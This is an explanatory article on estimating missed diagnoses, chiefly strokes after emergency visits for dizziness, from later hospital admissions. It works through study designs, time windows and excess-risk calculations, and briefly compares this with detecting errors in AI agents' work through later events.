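# Using later patient outcomes to find missed diagnoses, and later events to find errors in AI agents' work

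## Why a missed diagnosis is invisible on the day and visible later

A diagnostic error is, roughly, a wrong, late or missing explanation of a patient's health problem. The United States may have more than 12 million such errors a year, according to *Symptom-Disease Pair Analysis of Diagnostic Error (SPADE)* (Liberman and Newman-Toker, 2018). They are hard to count because a doctor who could see that a diagnosis was wrong would normally change it. Some researchers therefore look up what happened to patients in the days or weeks after doctors sent them home, and use those later events to estimate how often the first diagnosis was wrong.

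In an invented but ordinary case, a 61-year-old woman comes to an emergency department because she feels the room spinning. She has vomited twice, but she can move her arms and legs and her speech is clear. The doctor diagnoses benign paroxysmal positional vertigo, a harmless inner-ear disorder that causes brief spells of dizziness. He gives her something for the nausea and she goes home. Eight days later she wakes up unable to stand, and a hospital scan shows a stroke in the cerebellum, the part of the brain that coordinates balance.

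The doctor had little to go on that first day. According to Kerber, Sangha and colleagues (2026) in *Cumulative Incidence of Stroke Disability and Mortality Following Emergency Department Discharge*, about half of patients whose dizziness comes from a stroke have no typical stroke signs, such as a weak arm or slurred speech. A CT scan might well have shown nothing, since CT detects only 26% of fresh strokes, according to VanWagner, Doerr and Hernandez (2017) in *Posterior Inferior Cerebellar Infarct in a Younger Adult Male*. Even an early MRI can miss a stroke at the back of the brain. A structured bedside examination of eye movements and hearing does better, according to the case report *Posterior Circulation Stroke Misdiagnosed as Benign Paroxysmal Positional Vertigo* (2026), but a doctor who already believes the dizziness comes from the inner ear may not think to do it.

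Her chart contained only what the doctor wrote down, so if he never watched her walk, it doesn't mention that she staggered. Liberman and Newman-Toker regard this as a general problem: the charts where an error occurred tend to be the ones missing the findings a reviewer would need to recognise it. The hospital's database held even less, with little more than a date, a diagnosis code and the fact that she went home. Kerber and colleagues studied 77,315 such visits in southern California, and in 53% of them the main diagnosis was dizziness, with no cause given. An entry like that doesn't distinguish her from the thousands of people whose dizziness was harmless.

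VanWagner and colleagues describe a man in his late twenties who came in at eight in the morning with vertigo, headache and vomiting. The staff noted that his symptoms had resolved and sent him home. By eleven that night he was back, hardly able to walk, with a stroke in the cerebellum. *Hyperacute vestibular syndrome*, a paper about a specialist vertigo service, describes a 92-year-old who was sent home with a diagnosis of "possible" positional vertigo, although nobody had done the standard positioning test for it. He fell three times and went to another emergency department, four and then nine days after the first episode, before a scan showed the damage. Returning to a different hospital is known as crossover, and it means that the first hospital may never learn of its mistake. The first doctor often doesn't learn of it either. In *The data of diagnostic error*, Dhaliwal and Shojania observe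 that many visits end with a provisional diagnosis that only later testing or the course of the illness will settle, and they urge clinicians to keep lists of their patients and find out what happened to them.

### Error, missed opportunity and harm

The woman's doctor was wrong. Whether he did anything wrong is a separate question, and so is whether his being wrong hurt her.

The most widely quoted definition of diagnostic error, from the US National Academies' *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015), is the failure to "establish an accurate and timely explanation of the patient's health problem ..." or to "communicate that explanation to the patient". If a radiologist had spotted the stroke that evening but nobody had telephoned her, that would also be a diagnostic error. The committee deliberately left "timely" open, because a reasonable wait ranges from minutes for some diseases to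 months for others. It also chose to judge only the result, so a doctor who follows every guideline and still reaches the wrong answer has made a diagnostic error by this definition.

Hardeep Singh, a patient-safety researcher in Houston, uses a narrower concept. An essay on AHRQ PSNet, the patient-safety site of a US government health agency, describes the Academies' wording as good for conceptual thinking but hard to apply in a clinic. It proposes counting missed opportunities instead, meaning cases in which someone could have made the right diagnosis, or made it sooner, on the evidence available at the time, whether or not the patient was harmed. *Incidence, origins and avoidable harm of missed opportunities in diagnosis*, a review of records from 21 English general practices, used the same test of whether "something different could have been done" and excluded cases with no sign that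 anyone had a chance to intervene.

Misdiagnosis-related harm, as Liberman and Newman-Toker use the term, includes harm from failing to treat a disease the patient has, treating it late, or treating a disease the patient does not have.

The three do not always occur together, as variations on the woman's story show. In each version below, she goes home with the inner-ear diagnosis. Where a small stroke caused the dizziness, we assume that prompt treatment would have prevented the major stroke.

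| What was really the matter | Diagnostic error | Missed opportunity | Misdiagnosis-related harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small stroke. She staggered on her way out and nobody acted on it. A major stroke followed on day eight. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A small stroke. The doctor examined her fully and every finding pointed to the ear. A major stroke followed on day eight. | Yes | No | Yes |
| A small stroke. She staggered and nobody acted on it. No further stroke came. | Yes | Yes | No |
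| An inner-ear disorder. Long-standing high blood pressure caused a new stroke on day eight. | No | No | No |

In a billing database, a dizziness visit followed eight days later by a stroke admission looks the same whether the doctor ignored the patient's stagger, examined the patient properly and still missed the stroke, or saw a patient whose later stroke was unrelated to the dizziness. A missed stroke that is small and never gets worse leaves no later record, and such harmless errors probably outnumber the harmful ones.

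Researchers have not settled on one definition of diagnostic error. Khan, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Two decades of diagnostic safety research*, list five in wide use and note that the variety makes error rates hard to compare between studies. A figure for "diagnostic errors" means little unless readers know whether it counts wrong diagnoses, avoidable wrong diagnoses or injuries.

### Visits, events and comparisons

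Studies of later events use three terms. The *index visit* is the visit whose diagnosis is in question, here the woman's first trip to the emergency department. The *outcome event* is the later event that may show the diagnosis was wrong, here the stroke admission. It must be something that could plausibly explain the original symptoms and would be surprising if the first diagnosis had been right. The *observation window* is the period after the index visit in which researchers count such events. A two-day window would miss the woman's stroke admission, while a five-year window would include many strokes unrelated to the dizziness.

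A *cohort study* follows patients forward from the index visit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 people go home from emergency departments with harmless-sounding dizziness and 20 of them have a stroke within 30 days. Some people have strokes in any month, whatever took them to hospital, so the researcher also follows 10,000 people of similar age and health who went home with back pain, and finds 5 strokes. The *relative risk* is the first rate divided by the second, or 0.2% / 0.05% = 4, which means the dizzy patients were four times as likely to have a stroke. The background rate explains only about 5 of their 20 strokes, and missed strokes at the index visit are the obvious candidate to explain the other 15.

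In a *case-control study*, researchers work in the opposite direction, comparing people who have had the outcome with people who have not and looking back at what happened to each group earlier. Of 1,000 stroke patients, perhaps 30 had a dizziness visit in the month before admission, against 6 of 1,000 similar patients admitted for something else. Researchers usually summarize the comparison as an odds ratio, which here is the odds of an earlier dizziness visit among the stroke patients (30 to 970) divided by the odds among the other patients (6 to 994), or about 5. This design suits rare outcomes because researchers don't have to follow tens of thousands of people to find a few strokes. It cannot by itself give a dizzy patient's chance of having a stroke, because the researchers chose how many stroke patients to include.

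In diagnostic research, a *look-forward analysis* starts from patients with a symptom, and a *look-back analysis* starts from patients with the disease. People who use different ones can misunderstand each other. Kerber and colleagues looked forward and found a stroke admission within 30 days after about 1 in 830 dizziness visits. They contrast this with a 2022 report for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, which looked back from stroke patients and made a rough estimate that doctors at first miss up to 40% of strokes that present as dizziness. Both figures could be right, because the first is a share of dizziness visits and the second is a share of strokes. Kerber and colleagues call the look-back figure misleading as a guide to where to intervene, because it leaves out the large population that any new test would have to be used on. They have a point for that purpose, but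 a hospital that wants to know what share of its dizzy stroke patients it recognises has to divide by the number of those patients.

### Finding a rate and finding a case

Liberman and Newman-Toker named the statistical approach SPADE. An analyst picks a disease that doctors are known to miss and a symptom it can cause, such as stroke and dizziness. Using records of thousands of visits, the analyst looks back from diagnoses of the disease for earlier visits with the symptom, and forward from visits with the symptom for later diagnoses. If the two results agree, and diseases that should be unrelated don't show a similar rise after those visits, the analyst infers that doctors missed some cases of the disease at the first visit. The method requires no chart review and produces a rate that a health system can track from year to year.

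SPADE cannot identify which patients had a missed diagnosis. In the invented cohort, 15 of the 20 strokes exceed the background, but the figures don't show whether the woman is one of those 15. *Automating detection of diagnostic error of infectious diseases using machine learning* criticizes the method because it measures errors on average and is difficult to interpret for an individual.

An *electronic trigger* is a rule that searches health records for individual patients whose care fits a warning pattern, such as an emergency discharge followed by an unplanned admission within ten days. A trained reviewer then reads the notes from each patient's first visit and decides whether there was a missed opportunity. In *Types and Origins of Diagnostic Errors in Primary Care Settings*, Singh, Giardina and colleagues (2013) used errors found this way at two sites to work out which diseases doctors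 had missed and where the process had broken down. Billing codes would rarely show where the process broke down. However, reviews take time, reviewers disagree, and it is difficult to judge a decision fairly once one knows how it turned out.

The usual measure of a trigger is its *positive predictive value*, the share of flagged cases that reviewers confirm as errors. If they confirm 30 of 100 flagged cases, the value is 30%. It depends heavily on how common errors are among the records searched, as Kerber and colleagues show with a calculation about diagnostic tests. In their example, 100,000 dizzy patients go home and 40 of them have a disabling or fatal stroke within a month, which is about the rate the researchers observed. A test that catches 98% of those 40 and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else produces 39 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so even a test this accurate has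 a positive predictive value under 4%. Waiting for an outcome event eases this problem, because missed strokes are far more common among dizzy patients who have already come back with a stroke than among all dizzy patients. Reviewers who start with those patients waste much less time.

The two approaches also differ in what they count. SPADE measures misdiagnosis-related harm, so it counts a stroke that followed a faultless examination, while a reviewer looking for missed opportunities would not. SPADE does not count a case in which a clinician ignored a patient's stagger but no harm followed. Khan and colleagues note that some triggers can detect a delay before it causes harm. They recommend combining methods, and say the prevailing practice is to search for suspicious cases and then conduct a standardised chart review.

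The statistical work goes back to a Canadian study, *The risk of missed diagnosis of acute myocardial infarction*. In it, Schull, Vermeulen and Stukel (2006) linked the records of 19,663 heart attack patients in Ontario to any emergency visit in the seven days before admission. They counted a heart attack as missed if the diagnosis at the earlier visit was on a list of cardiac symptoms and illnesses, and found that 2.1% were missed. In 2007 Vermeulen and Schull published a study of missed subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain. In 2011 Kim, Fullerton and Johnston worked forward in time, following patients discharged with dizziness. Then Newman-Toker, Moy and colleagues (2014), in *Missed diagnosis of stroke in the emergency department*, linked hospital and emergency records from nine US states. They compared the symptoms seen at earlier visits with the symptoms they would expect,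 and proposed looking back to find dangerous pairs of symptom and disease and looking forward to monitor them. SPADE combined these approaches in 2018, with a list of checks for distinguishing real patterns from coincidences. In an editorial, Dhaliwal and Shojania welcomed SPADE as something for large organisations to pilot, but thought it was not yet ready for high-stakes comparisons between institutions.

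### The same question about AI agents

The woman accepted a diagnosis that she had no means of judging. Someone who hands a task to an AI agent, a program that carries out many steps on its own, is often in a similar position. People delegate a tax calculation or a piece of software partly because they could not do it themselves, and they accept the result because it looks right. If it is wrong, the evidence may arrive months later, when the tax office queries the return or the program fails in use. This is *delayed ground truth*, evidence about whether the work was right that comes only after someone has accepted it. Delivery corresponds to the index visit, and the later failure corresponds to the outcome event. Medicine has two advantages, however. Hospitals already record stroke admissions, at least for billing, and neurologists know roughly how soon a missed small stroke tends to be followed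 by a large one. For much of the work that agents do, including writing code, someone would first have to decide which later events to record and how long to wait for them.

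## Choosing the symptom, the disease and the time window

Before counting missed diagnoses, an analyst has to choose a symptom, a disease and the number of days to allow between them. A stroke admission eight days after a visit for dizziness suggests a missed diagnosis because dizziness can be an early symptom of stroke, but a kidney stone eight days after the same visit does not. A poor choice can produce an error rate that bears little relation to how many errors were made.

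### Pairs that work

The disease must be able to cause the symptom, and doctors must be able to mistake the symptom for a sign of something harmless. Few emergency doctors send home a patient who suddenly cannot move one arm, so a search for missed strokes among such patients would find few. If untreated, the disease must also soon worsen or return in a way that leaves a record, usually a hospital admission.

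Liberman and Newman-Toker expect their method to work for any disease with a high short-term risk of getting worse or recurring. Besides dizziness with stroke, they pair headache with a bleeding aneurysm, chest pain with heart attack, and fever with meningitis. They estimate that missed vascular events and infections account for at least a third of all misdiagnosis-related harm. An analyst can also group symptoms, for instance by counting visits for chest pain, breathlessness, abdominal pain or fainting before a heart attack.

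Neurologists have disagreed about whether dizziness alone can warn of stroke. A transient ischaemic attack (TIA) is a brief loss of blood flow to part of the brain, with symptoms that clear within a day. Widely used US criteria exclude attacks of vertigo alone, because vertigo often has another cause. In *Diagnosis of non-consensus transient ischaemic attacks with focal, negative, and non-progressive symptoms*, Tuna and Rothwell (2021) tested that exclusion by checking how many patients later had strokes. In a population of 92,728 people in Oxfordshire, they found 570 patients with sudden, isolated symptoms of the kinds the criteria exclude, 210 of whom had only vertigo or unsteadiness. Within 90 days of the attack, 10.6% of the 570 had a stroke, close to the 11.6% after a classic TIA. The vertigo group was too small for a reliable figure of its own. The study also left out vague light-headedness,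 which a hospital database may well record as dizziness.

The same study shows why the consequences of a missed diagnosis appear soon. Among patients with these isolated symptoms, 1.3% of those who received aspirin or a similar drug had a stroke within 90 days of seeking care, compared with 9.8% of those who received neither. The study did not assign treatment at random, so the difference may exaggerate the benefit, but randomised trials of aspirin also found fewer early strokes.

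### How many days to count

The risk of stroke after a TIA is concentrated in the first few days. *A 5 Decade Analysis of Incidence Trends of Ischemic Stroke* (2020) pooled studies covering 206,455 patients and estimated that 2.4% had a stroke within 2 days, 3.8% within 7, 4.1% within 30 and 4.7% within 90. An older study of emergency patients, cited in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of stroke risk after transient ischaemic attack*, found a higher 90-day risk of 10.5%, but again about half of the strokes came in the first two days. The risk after a minor stroke seems to be falling too. *Ninety-Day Stroke Recurrence in Minor Stroke* (Lim, Ma and colleagues, 2024) estimated it at 8.6% over 90 days and found that it fell by about 0.6 percentage points for each later year of publication.

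This curve makes it possible to work out roughly what different windows would catch. The invented cohort of 10,000 dizzy patients had 20 strokes in 30 days, of which 15 were excess and 5 were background. If the excess strokes follow the pooled TIA curve and the background strokes arrive at a steady rate, the counts would be:

| Window | Strokes after a missed diagnosis | Unrelated strokes |
|---|---|---|
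| 2 days | 9 | fewer than 1 |
| 7 days | 14 | 1 |
| 30 days | 15 | 5 |
| 90 days | 17 | 15 |

A two-day window includes almost no unrelated strokes but leaves out nearly half of the missed diagnoses. Extending the window from 30 days to 90 adds two missed diagnoses and ten unrelated strokes. The analyst can subtract an estimate of the unrelated strokes, but the more there are, the more the result varies by chance.

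A one-week window would miss the woman whose stroke came on day eight, although it looks efficient on these numbers. Some causes of stroke also work more slowly than a TIA. *Missed diagnosis of stroke in the emergency department* gives the example of a tear in a neck artery that first causes a headache and then, on day 31, a stroke. That study's own 30-day window would miss it by a day. Waiting a full year would mostly add strokes that are weak evidence of a missed diagnosis at the first visit. Epocrates' *Long-term stroke risk remains high after TIA or minor stroke* (2025), a summary of a meta-analysis, reports that 61.7% of first-year strokes come in the first 90 days. From the second year, the rate is just under 2 per 100 patients a year.

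### Looking back from stroke admissions

In their nine-state look-back analysis of 2014, Newman-Toker, Moy and colleagues started with all 198,819 adult admissions for stroke through an emergency department in 2009 and kept the 187,188 with usable records. They then searched the 30 days before each admission for treat-and-release visits, in which the emergency department sent the patient home.

Such a visit preceded 28,248 of the admissions, or 15.1%. At 4,439 of these visits the doctor diagnosed acute cerebrovascular disease, so the problem was not missed. Excluding them left 23,809 "potential" misses, or 12.7% of stroke admissions. This figure overcounts misses, since it includes anyone who visited an emergency department for an unrelated problem, such as a sprained ankle, and had a stroke three weeks later. It also appears to include 1,339 visits at which the doctor diagnosed a TIA.

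The next step is to separate likely misses from coincidences by finding complaints that are unusually common at these earlier visits. The researchers compared the mix of diagnoses at these visits with the mix at all treat-and-release visits. They had picked dizziness and headache beforehand as symptoms that strokes cause and doctors misread, and back and abdominal pain as symptoms that strokes rarely cause.

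| Diagnosis at the earlier visit | Share of visits before a stroke admission (observed) | Share of all treat-and-release visits (expected) | Observed / expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dizziness | 3.67% | 1.53% | 2.40 |
| Headache | 5.13% | 2.65% | 1.94 |
| Back problems | 2.40% | 3.06% | 0.78 |
| Abdominal pain | 2.29% | 4.43% | 0.52 |

The ratio for back problems is below 1 because visits with a stroke diagnosis make up a large part of the observed column, which lowers every other share, since the shares must add up to 100%. It does not mean that back pain protects against stroke. Without the stroke visits, the ratio for back problems rises to about 0.93, close to no association, and the ratio for dizziness rises to about 2.8.

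Finally, the researchers plotted the visits by the number of days before admission. Dizziness and headache visits clustered in the last few days, with the highest risk in the 48 hours after discharge, as one would expect if the symptoms came from small strokes or TIAs that preceded a large one. Back and abdominal pain visits were spread evenly over the 30 days. This timing is harder to attribute to other causes than the ratios are. People prone to strokes might have more headaches all year round, but those headaches would not cluster just before the stroke.

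The type of stroke also matched the symptom. Among patients sent home with a headache diagnosis, 27% turned out to have bleeding in or around the brain, which often causes headache, compared with 6% of those sent home with dizziness.

The study counted 2,243 patients with an earlier dizziness or headache diagnosis as "probable" misses, or 1.2% of stroke admissions. Applied nationally, the probable and potential rates give 15,000 to 165,000 missed strokes and TIAs a year. The true number could lie well inside that range, because visits with other diagnoses also clustered before admission. Some patients with strokes in the cerebellum, for example, are first sent home with a diagnosis of gastroenteritis. But in calculating the 1.2%, the study didn't subtract the dizziness and headache diagnoses expected at their usual rates. If dizziness had been no more common than usual at these visits, the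 study would still have found about 40% as many dizziness cases. The 1.2% is therefore not a strict minimum, though the researchers call it conservative and are probably right, given what it leaves out.

### Who the study found at higher risk

Age made the largest difference of any patient characteristic. A probable miss occurred in 3.98% of stroke patients aged 18 to 44 and 0.59% of those aged 75 or over. After adjustment for other characteristics, men had 25% lower odds of a probable miss than women. Compared with white patients, the odds were 18% higher for Black patients, 29% higher for Asian and Pacific Islander patients and 30% higher for Hispanic patients. Privately insured patients had higher odds than those on Medicare or Medicaid, the US public programmes for older people and people with low incomes. Patients who had left the first visit against medical advice had nearly three times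 the odds, though there were only 81 of them.

Some of this may come from how the study defined a miss. Women have more harmless dizziness and headaches than men. This gives doctors more reason to assume a harmless cause, but it also means that women will have more coincidental visits of the kind the study counted as misses. The researchers accept that the associations they found may be partly specific to headache and dizziness. A study of strokes first diagnosed as confusion or fatigue might find a different group at risk. The higher odds at non-teaching hospitals (45%) and at hospitals with few emergency visits (57%) need similar caution.

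### Heart attack and sepsis

Kaiser Permanente, a US organisation, both insures and treats its members, so it can often tell when they go to an outside hospital. In *Missed acute myocardial infarction in the emergency department*, Sharp, Baecker and colleagues used its records from 2009 to 2017 to look back from 44,473 heart attack admissions. They found 2,874 treat-and-release emergency visits in the preceding 30 days. Chest pain and shortness of breath stood out among the plausible diagnoses, and the researchers counted 574 probable misses, or 1.3% of the admissions.

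That rate is almost the same as the one for stroke, but here the symptom, chest pain, is the textbook sign of the disease. The doctors therefore probably considered a heart attack and wrongly ruled it out. Teaching doctors about unusual symptoms might help with stroke but do little for heart attacks. Sharp and colleagues warn that the rate is already so low that it may be difficult to reduce further.

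Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, gives a less obvious result. Nassery, Horberg and colleagues (2021), in *Antecedent treat-and-release diagnoses prior to sepsis hospitalization among adult emergency department patients*, examined 3,468 sepsis admissions in another part of Kaiser Permanente and found 766 treat-and-release visits in the month before. Among the 20 most common diagnoses at those visits, two stood out. Fluid and electrolyte disorders, which include dehydration, appeared 2.66 times as often as expected, and altered mental status, such as new confusion, 2.82 times. Both clustered close to the admission. An undiagnosed infection can cause either one.

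Searching 20 diagnoses for the ones that stand out is more likely to produce a chance finding than naming two in advance, which is why the clustering matters here. The two diagnoses preceded only about 2% of sepsis admissions. Most of the 766 visits had a different diagnosis, and the ratios can't be used to tell how many of those were misses.

AHRQ PSNet's summary of *An estimate of missed pediatric sepsis in the emergency department* (2021) reports that about 8% of children admitted with sepsis had been treated and released in the previous 7 days. This rate is four times as high as the adult study's, despite the shorter window, because the pediatric study counted every earlier visit as a potential miss.

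### Letting the records set the window

Researchers usually fix the window in advance from what they know of the disease. Miller, Cavanaugh and colleagues (2023), in *A comprehensive framework to estimate the frequency, duration, and risk factors*, estimated it from insurance claims instead. For each day before a diagnosis, they counted visits for anything that could have been the disease, including its symptoms and illnesses that resemble it. Months before the diagnosis, the daily count follows a nearly straight line. The window opens on the day when the count begins to rise above that line. Inside the window, the estimated number of missed opportunities on day *t* is

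*m*(*t*) = *y*(*t*) − (*b*₀ + *b*₁*t*)

where *y*(*t*) is the number of visits observed and the part in brackets is the earlier line carried forward.

The rise in suspicious-looking visits began 39 days before diagnosis for stroke, 40 days for heart attack and 114 days for tuberculosis. The customary 30-day window is therefore only slightly short for stroke and heart attack. Subtracting the earlier trend matters because that trend accounts for more than half of the suspicious-looking visits in the heart attack window.

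Miller and colleagues estimate that about a fifth of heart attack patients had at least one missed opportunity for diagnosis, far above the 1.3% from Kaiser Permanente. They counted many more kinds of visit, and about three-quarters of the missed opportunities they found were in outpatient clinics, which the emergency studies did not cover.

### Diseases that fit badly

Undiagnosed diabetes and high blood pressure cause harm over years. Someone whose doctor misses diabetes is not much more likely to be hospitalized in the next month than in any other month, so the harm never forms a cluster that stands out from the usual rate of hospitalization. A longer window doesn't help, because it also includes years of unrelated illness.

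Tuberculosis and most cancers develop faster than that, but they often begin with a cough, tiredness or weight loss, which have many other causes. For these diseases, Liberman and Newman-Toker suggest combining several symptoms with patterns of visits and tests, such as a rise in new complaints to a family doctor in the six months before a cancer diagnosis. Screening is a partial exception, because when a cancer is found between two scheduled scans, reviewers can re-examine the earlier one.

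Miller and colleagues estimated that 64% to 82% of tuberculosis patients had a missed opportunity for diagnosis, depending on whether the excess visits were assumed to be concentrated in fewer patients or spread across more. For stroke, the estimate ranged only from 6.9% to 8.3% under the same assumptions.

Researchers often measure time to diagnosis instead, which doesn't depend on a later emergency. *Health system delay in pulmonary tuberculosis treatment* followed the records of 241 Croatian patients from their first consultation to the start of treatment. The median was 15 days, but almost 30% still had no diagnosis after 30 days, so a 30-day window would have missed them. In north-west Iran, *The probability of diagnostic delays for tuberculosis and its associated risk factors* found that the median delay fell from 68 days to 31 over 12 years. The Iranian study counted from the first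 symptom, so its figures include the time patients waited before seeing a doctor and are not comparable with the Croatian ones.

An interval also doesn't show how long is too long. The Croatian researchers called a delay "long" if it exceeded the median, which labels about half of the patients as delayed however quickly doctors work. A health service can use such intervals to see whether diagnosis is getting faster, but calling one an error still requires judging when a doctor could first have recognised the disease.

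## Following discharged patients forward and counting the excess

Looking back from stroke admissions gives the share of strokes that came after a suspicious visit. To learn the risk among the dizzy patients it sends home, an emergency department has to follow them forward, count the strokes they have, and subtract the number that would have happened anyway.

### From a list of discharges to a rate

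Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Dizzy Stroke ED Specs*, the instructions for a proposed hospital quality measure, set out the full procedure. The analyst first lists every patient who went home from the emergency department during a three-year period with "benign dizziness" as the main diagnosis. That label covers both named inner-ear disorders and dizziness with no cause given. A patient's first such discharge is the index visit, and she can have a new one only after 360 days. If she comes back two weeks later, still dizzy, and goes home again, the second visit doesn't count, because otherwise one stroke could be counted as two misses.

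The analyst must also leave out patients whose doctors already suspected a stroke. Including only people who went home with a harmless diagnosis excludes most of them. In *Statistical insights for crude-rate-based operational measures of misdiagnosis-related harms*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2021) studied clinic visits in Taiwan and also removed anyone the clinic admitted or referred to an emergency department, since those doctors had evidently not accepted a harmless explanation.

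The next step is to search for later admissions at any hospital, because patients may go to a different one the second time. Insurance claims and national or state databases make this possible. For example, Kim, Fullerton and Johnston (2011) followed all adults who went home from California emergency departments in the first half of 2005 with dizziness or vertigo as the main diagnosis.

The diagnosis codes in such records are imperfect but usable. The National Quality Forum, a US organisation that evaluates health care measures, assessed the Johns Hopkins measure in its *Measure Worksheet*. The worksheet cites a study in which the codes identified 86% of strokes, and 90% of the admissions coded as stroke were strokes. Missing 14% of strokes shrinks the excess by about 14%. False stroke codes distort the excess less if they occur at a steady rate, because they then add equally to the observed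 and expected counts and cancel out in the subtraction.

A full count needs death records as well as admissions, because a patient who dies of a stroke at home is never admitted for it. The Johns Hopkins measure counts only admissions. It also drops patients who did not stay enrolled with their insurer for 360 days after the visit. Unless the analyst makes an exception for deaths, that rule removes some of the patients who were harmed most.

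The analyst then counts strokes by day or week after the visit. In records of 56,746 Kaiser Permanente visits, Johns Hopkins Medicine found a high weekly rate in the first few weeks, followed by a lower and fairly steady one. The measure treats the steady rate as the background and calculates

*E* = *d*₁/*n*₁ − (*d*₂/9)/*n*₂

where *E* is the excess risk over 30 days, *d*₁ is the number of patients with a stroke admission in days 1 to 30, *n*₁ is the number of index visits, *d*₂ is the number with a first stroke admission in days 91 to 360, and *n*₂ is the number who had no stroke in the first 90 days. The 9 is there because days 91 to 360 contain nine periods of 30 days. In the invented cohort of 10,000 dizzy patients, 20 had a stroke in the first month. If 45 more had one in days 91 to 360, the expected number for a month is 5 and the excess is 15 per 10,000.

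### What to subtract

The expected number is how many of these patients would have had a stroke if every diagnosis had been right. Nobody can observe this number, so analysts estimate it in one of several ways, and the choice of method can matter a good deal.

Johns Hopkins Medicine uses the same patients' later stroke rate as the baseline. Someone with high blood pressure in the first month probably still has it in the sixth, so differences between hospitals in their patients' age, poverty or health largely cancel out, and the analyst doesn't need a separate comparison group. But the method assumes that strokes after day 90 have nothing to do with the index visit, and reviewers for the National Quality Forum questioned that. A patient whose doctor missed a TIA also missed out on preventive drugs, and might remain at higher risk for months. That would make the baseline too high and the excess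 too low, which is why the measure's designers call it conservative. The excess will look too big, however, if the dizziness visit leads some patients to start treatment for high blood pressure or if the frailest patients die early, because the later rate will then be lower than the true background rate in the first month.

Researchers can also compare the dizzy patients with similar people who came to hospital for something unrelated. That complaint should bring people in suddenly and have no known link to stroke. *Risk of future stroke in patients with a diagnosis of peripheral vertigo* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used appendicitis and stones in the ureter, with 4,367 matched patients in each group. Both groups are compared over the same days after the visit, so the method doesn't depend on the background rate of stroke staying constant for a year. It does depend on how well the patients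 are matched, and researchers can match only on what the records contain. Hospital records seldom contain much about smoking, diet or exercise.

A looser version compares dizzy patients with all other emergency patients and adjusts statistically for differences between the groups. A Taiwanese study, *Increased Risk of Vascular Events in Emergency Room Patients*, found that 4.7% of 1,118 dizzy patients had a stroke or heart problem within three years, compared with 1.8% of the others. After adjustment for age, other illnesses, income and other factors, the dizzy patients had about twice the risk during the first year. Over periods this long, much of the difference may come from the dizzy patients' general health.

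The general population is the weakest baseline for finding missed diagnoses, even though its stroke rates are known precisely for each age and sex. People who go to an emergency department with dizziness are likely to be less healthy than their neighbours, so the excess would include strokes caused by their poorer health. Reuters Health describes another Taiwanese study, which compared 3,021 people admitted to hospital with vertigo to 3,021 appendectomy patients, who stood in for the general population. The vertigo patients were three times as likely to have a stroke over four years. That result may help doctors decide whom to follow up, but a stroke in the third year is poor evidence that the first diagnosis was wrong.

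### The Ontario study

In *Outcomes among patients discharged from the emergency department with a diagnosis of peripheral vertigo*, Atzema, Grewal and colleagues (2016) followed all adults whom Ontario emergency departments sent home between 2006 and 2011 with an inner-ear disorder as the main diagnosis. Of these 41,794 patients, 76 (0.18%) had a stroke within 30 days. The researchers compared them with patients sent home with renal colic, the pain of a kidney stone. They paired patients from the two groups by propensity score, the estimated probability that a patient belongs to one group rather than the other, given characteristics such as age and existing illnesses.

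The inner-ear patients were 9.3 times as likely as the matched renal-colic patients to have a stroke within 30 days. If the whole inner-ear group had had the renal-colic patients' risk, we would expect about 8 strokes (76 / 9.3) instead of 76. The excess is about 68 strokes, or 1.6 per 1,000 discharges.

This calculation is slightly improper, because the 9.3 comes from the matched patients only, while the 76 strokes come from everyone. The published confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) makes it possible to work out roughly how much that matters. For two groups of equal size with *a* and *c* strokes, the relative risk is *a*/*c*, and the standard error of its logarithm, which determines the width of the interval, is about

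√(1/*a* + 1/*c*)

The interval for 30 days, 4.3 to 20.3, fits about 65 strokes among the matched inner-ear patients and 7 among the renal-colic patients, which leaves around 11 among inner-ear patients who had no match. Kidney stones are most common in middle age, so the unmatched patients were probably older and had a higher background risk. The expected total of 8 is therefore probably a little low. The matched patients alone had an excess of 58 strokes. The total excess is between 58 and 69, or 1.4 to 1.7 per 1,000, depending on how many of the other 11 strokes were background.

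The excess is also much less uncertain than the relative risk. A relative risk of 4.3 would imply 18 expected strokes and an excess of 58, while one of 20.3 would imply 4 expected strokes and an excess of 72. Because the expected number is so small, even a large percentage error in it changes the excess little. Chance variation in the 76 observed strokes, about 17 either way, matters more.

The same back-calculation works for the other reported periods. Because the stroke counts below are back-calculated, they are approximate, and the one-year counts could easily be off by ten.

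| Time since visit | Relative risk (95% confidence interval) | Strokes in matched inner-ear patients | Strokes in renal-colic patients | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 50.0 (6.9 to 362) | 50 | 1 | 49 |
| 30 days | 9.3 (4.3 to 20.3) | 65 | 7 | 58 |
| 90 days | 6.1 (3.5 to 10.7) | 86 | 14 | 72 |
| 1 year | 2.5 (1.8 to 3.5) | 122 | 49 | 73 |

The relative risk falls from 50 to 2.5, while the excess grows for about three months and then levels off. After day 90 each group had roughly 35 further strokes, so by then the inner-ear patients seem to have been at no greater risk than the people with kidney stones. The relative risk keeps falling only because ordinary strokes accumulate in both groups and dilute the early difference. The inner-ear patients' later rate was close to that of a separate group with an unrelated complaint, which also gives some support to the Johns Hopkins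 baseline.

The 50-fold figure is the most striking in the study and the least reliable. It seems to rest on a single stroke among the renal-colic patients, and a second would have halved it. *Validation of the Sudbury Vertigo Risk Score*, a later Canadian study, repeats it in its summary without the confidence interval. Atzema and colleagues were more careful, calling early stroke after these visits "extremely low" in frequency while concluding that the raised relative risk pointed to some misdiagnosis. Both statements are right. A patient sent home with an inner-ear diagnosis had more than a 99.8% chance of avoiding a stroke that month, but the background rate would explain only a minority of the strokes that did occur. It would take further evidence to show whether doctors missed them at the first visit.

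### When a simple rate misleads

Hospitals often track these events with a crude rate, which Zhu and colleagues define as

*R* = *d* / (*nL*)

where *d* is the number of events in a period, *n* is the number of patients at risk when the period begins, and *L* is the length of the period. A hospital's data server can usually produce these counts without releasing anyone's full record to a statistician, so the rate is quick to update.

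The formula counts everyone present at the start as at risk until the end, but some patients die, change insurer or have their stroke partway through. Suppose 10,000 patients begin a 90-day period and 4,000 of them leave the insurer halfway. There are 30 strokes in the first half and 18 in the second. The risk is 0.3% in each half (30 out of 10,000, then 18 out of the remaining 6,000), or 0.6% in total. The formula gives 48 out of 10,000, or 0.48%, which is a fifth too low. If this underestimate occurs mainly in the later period used as a baseline, the expected number of strokes will be too low and the excess too high.

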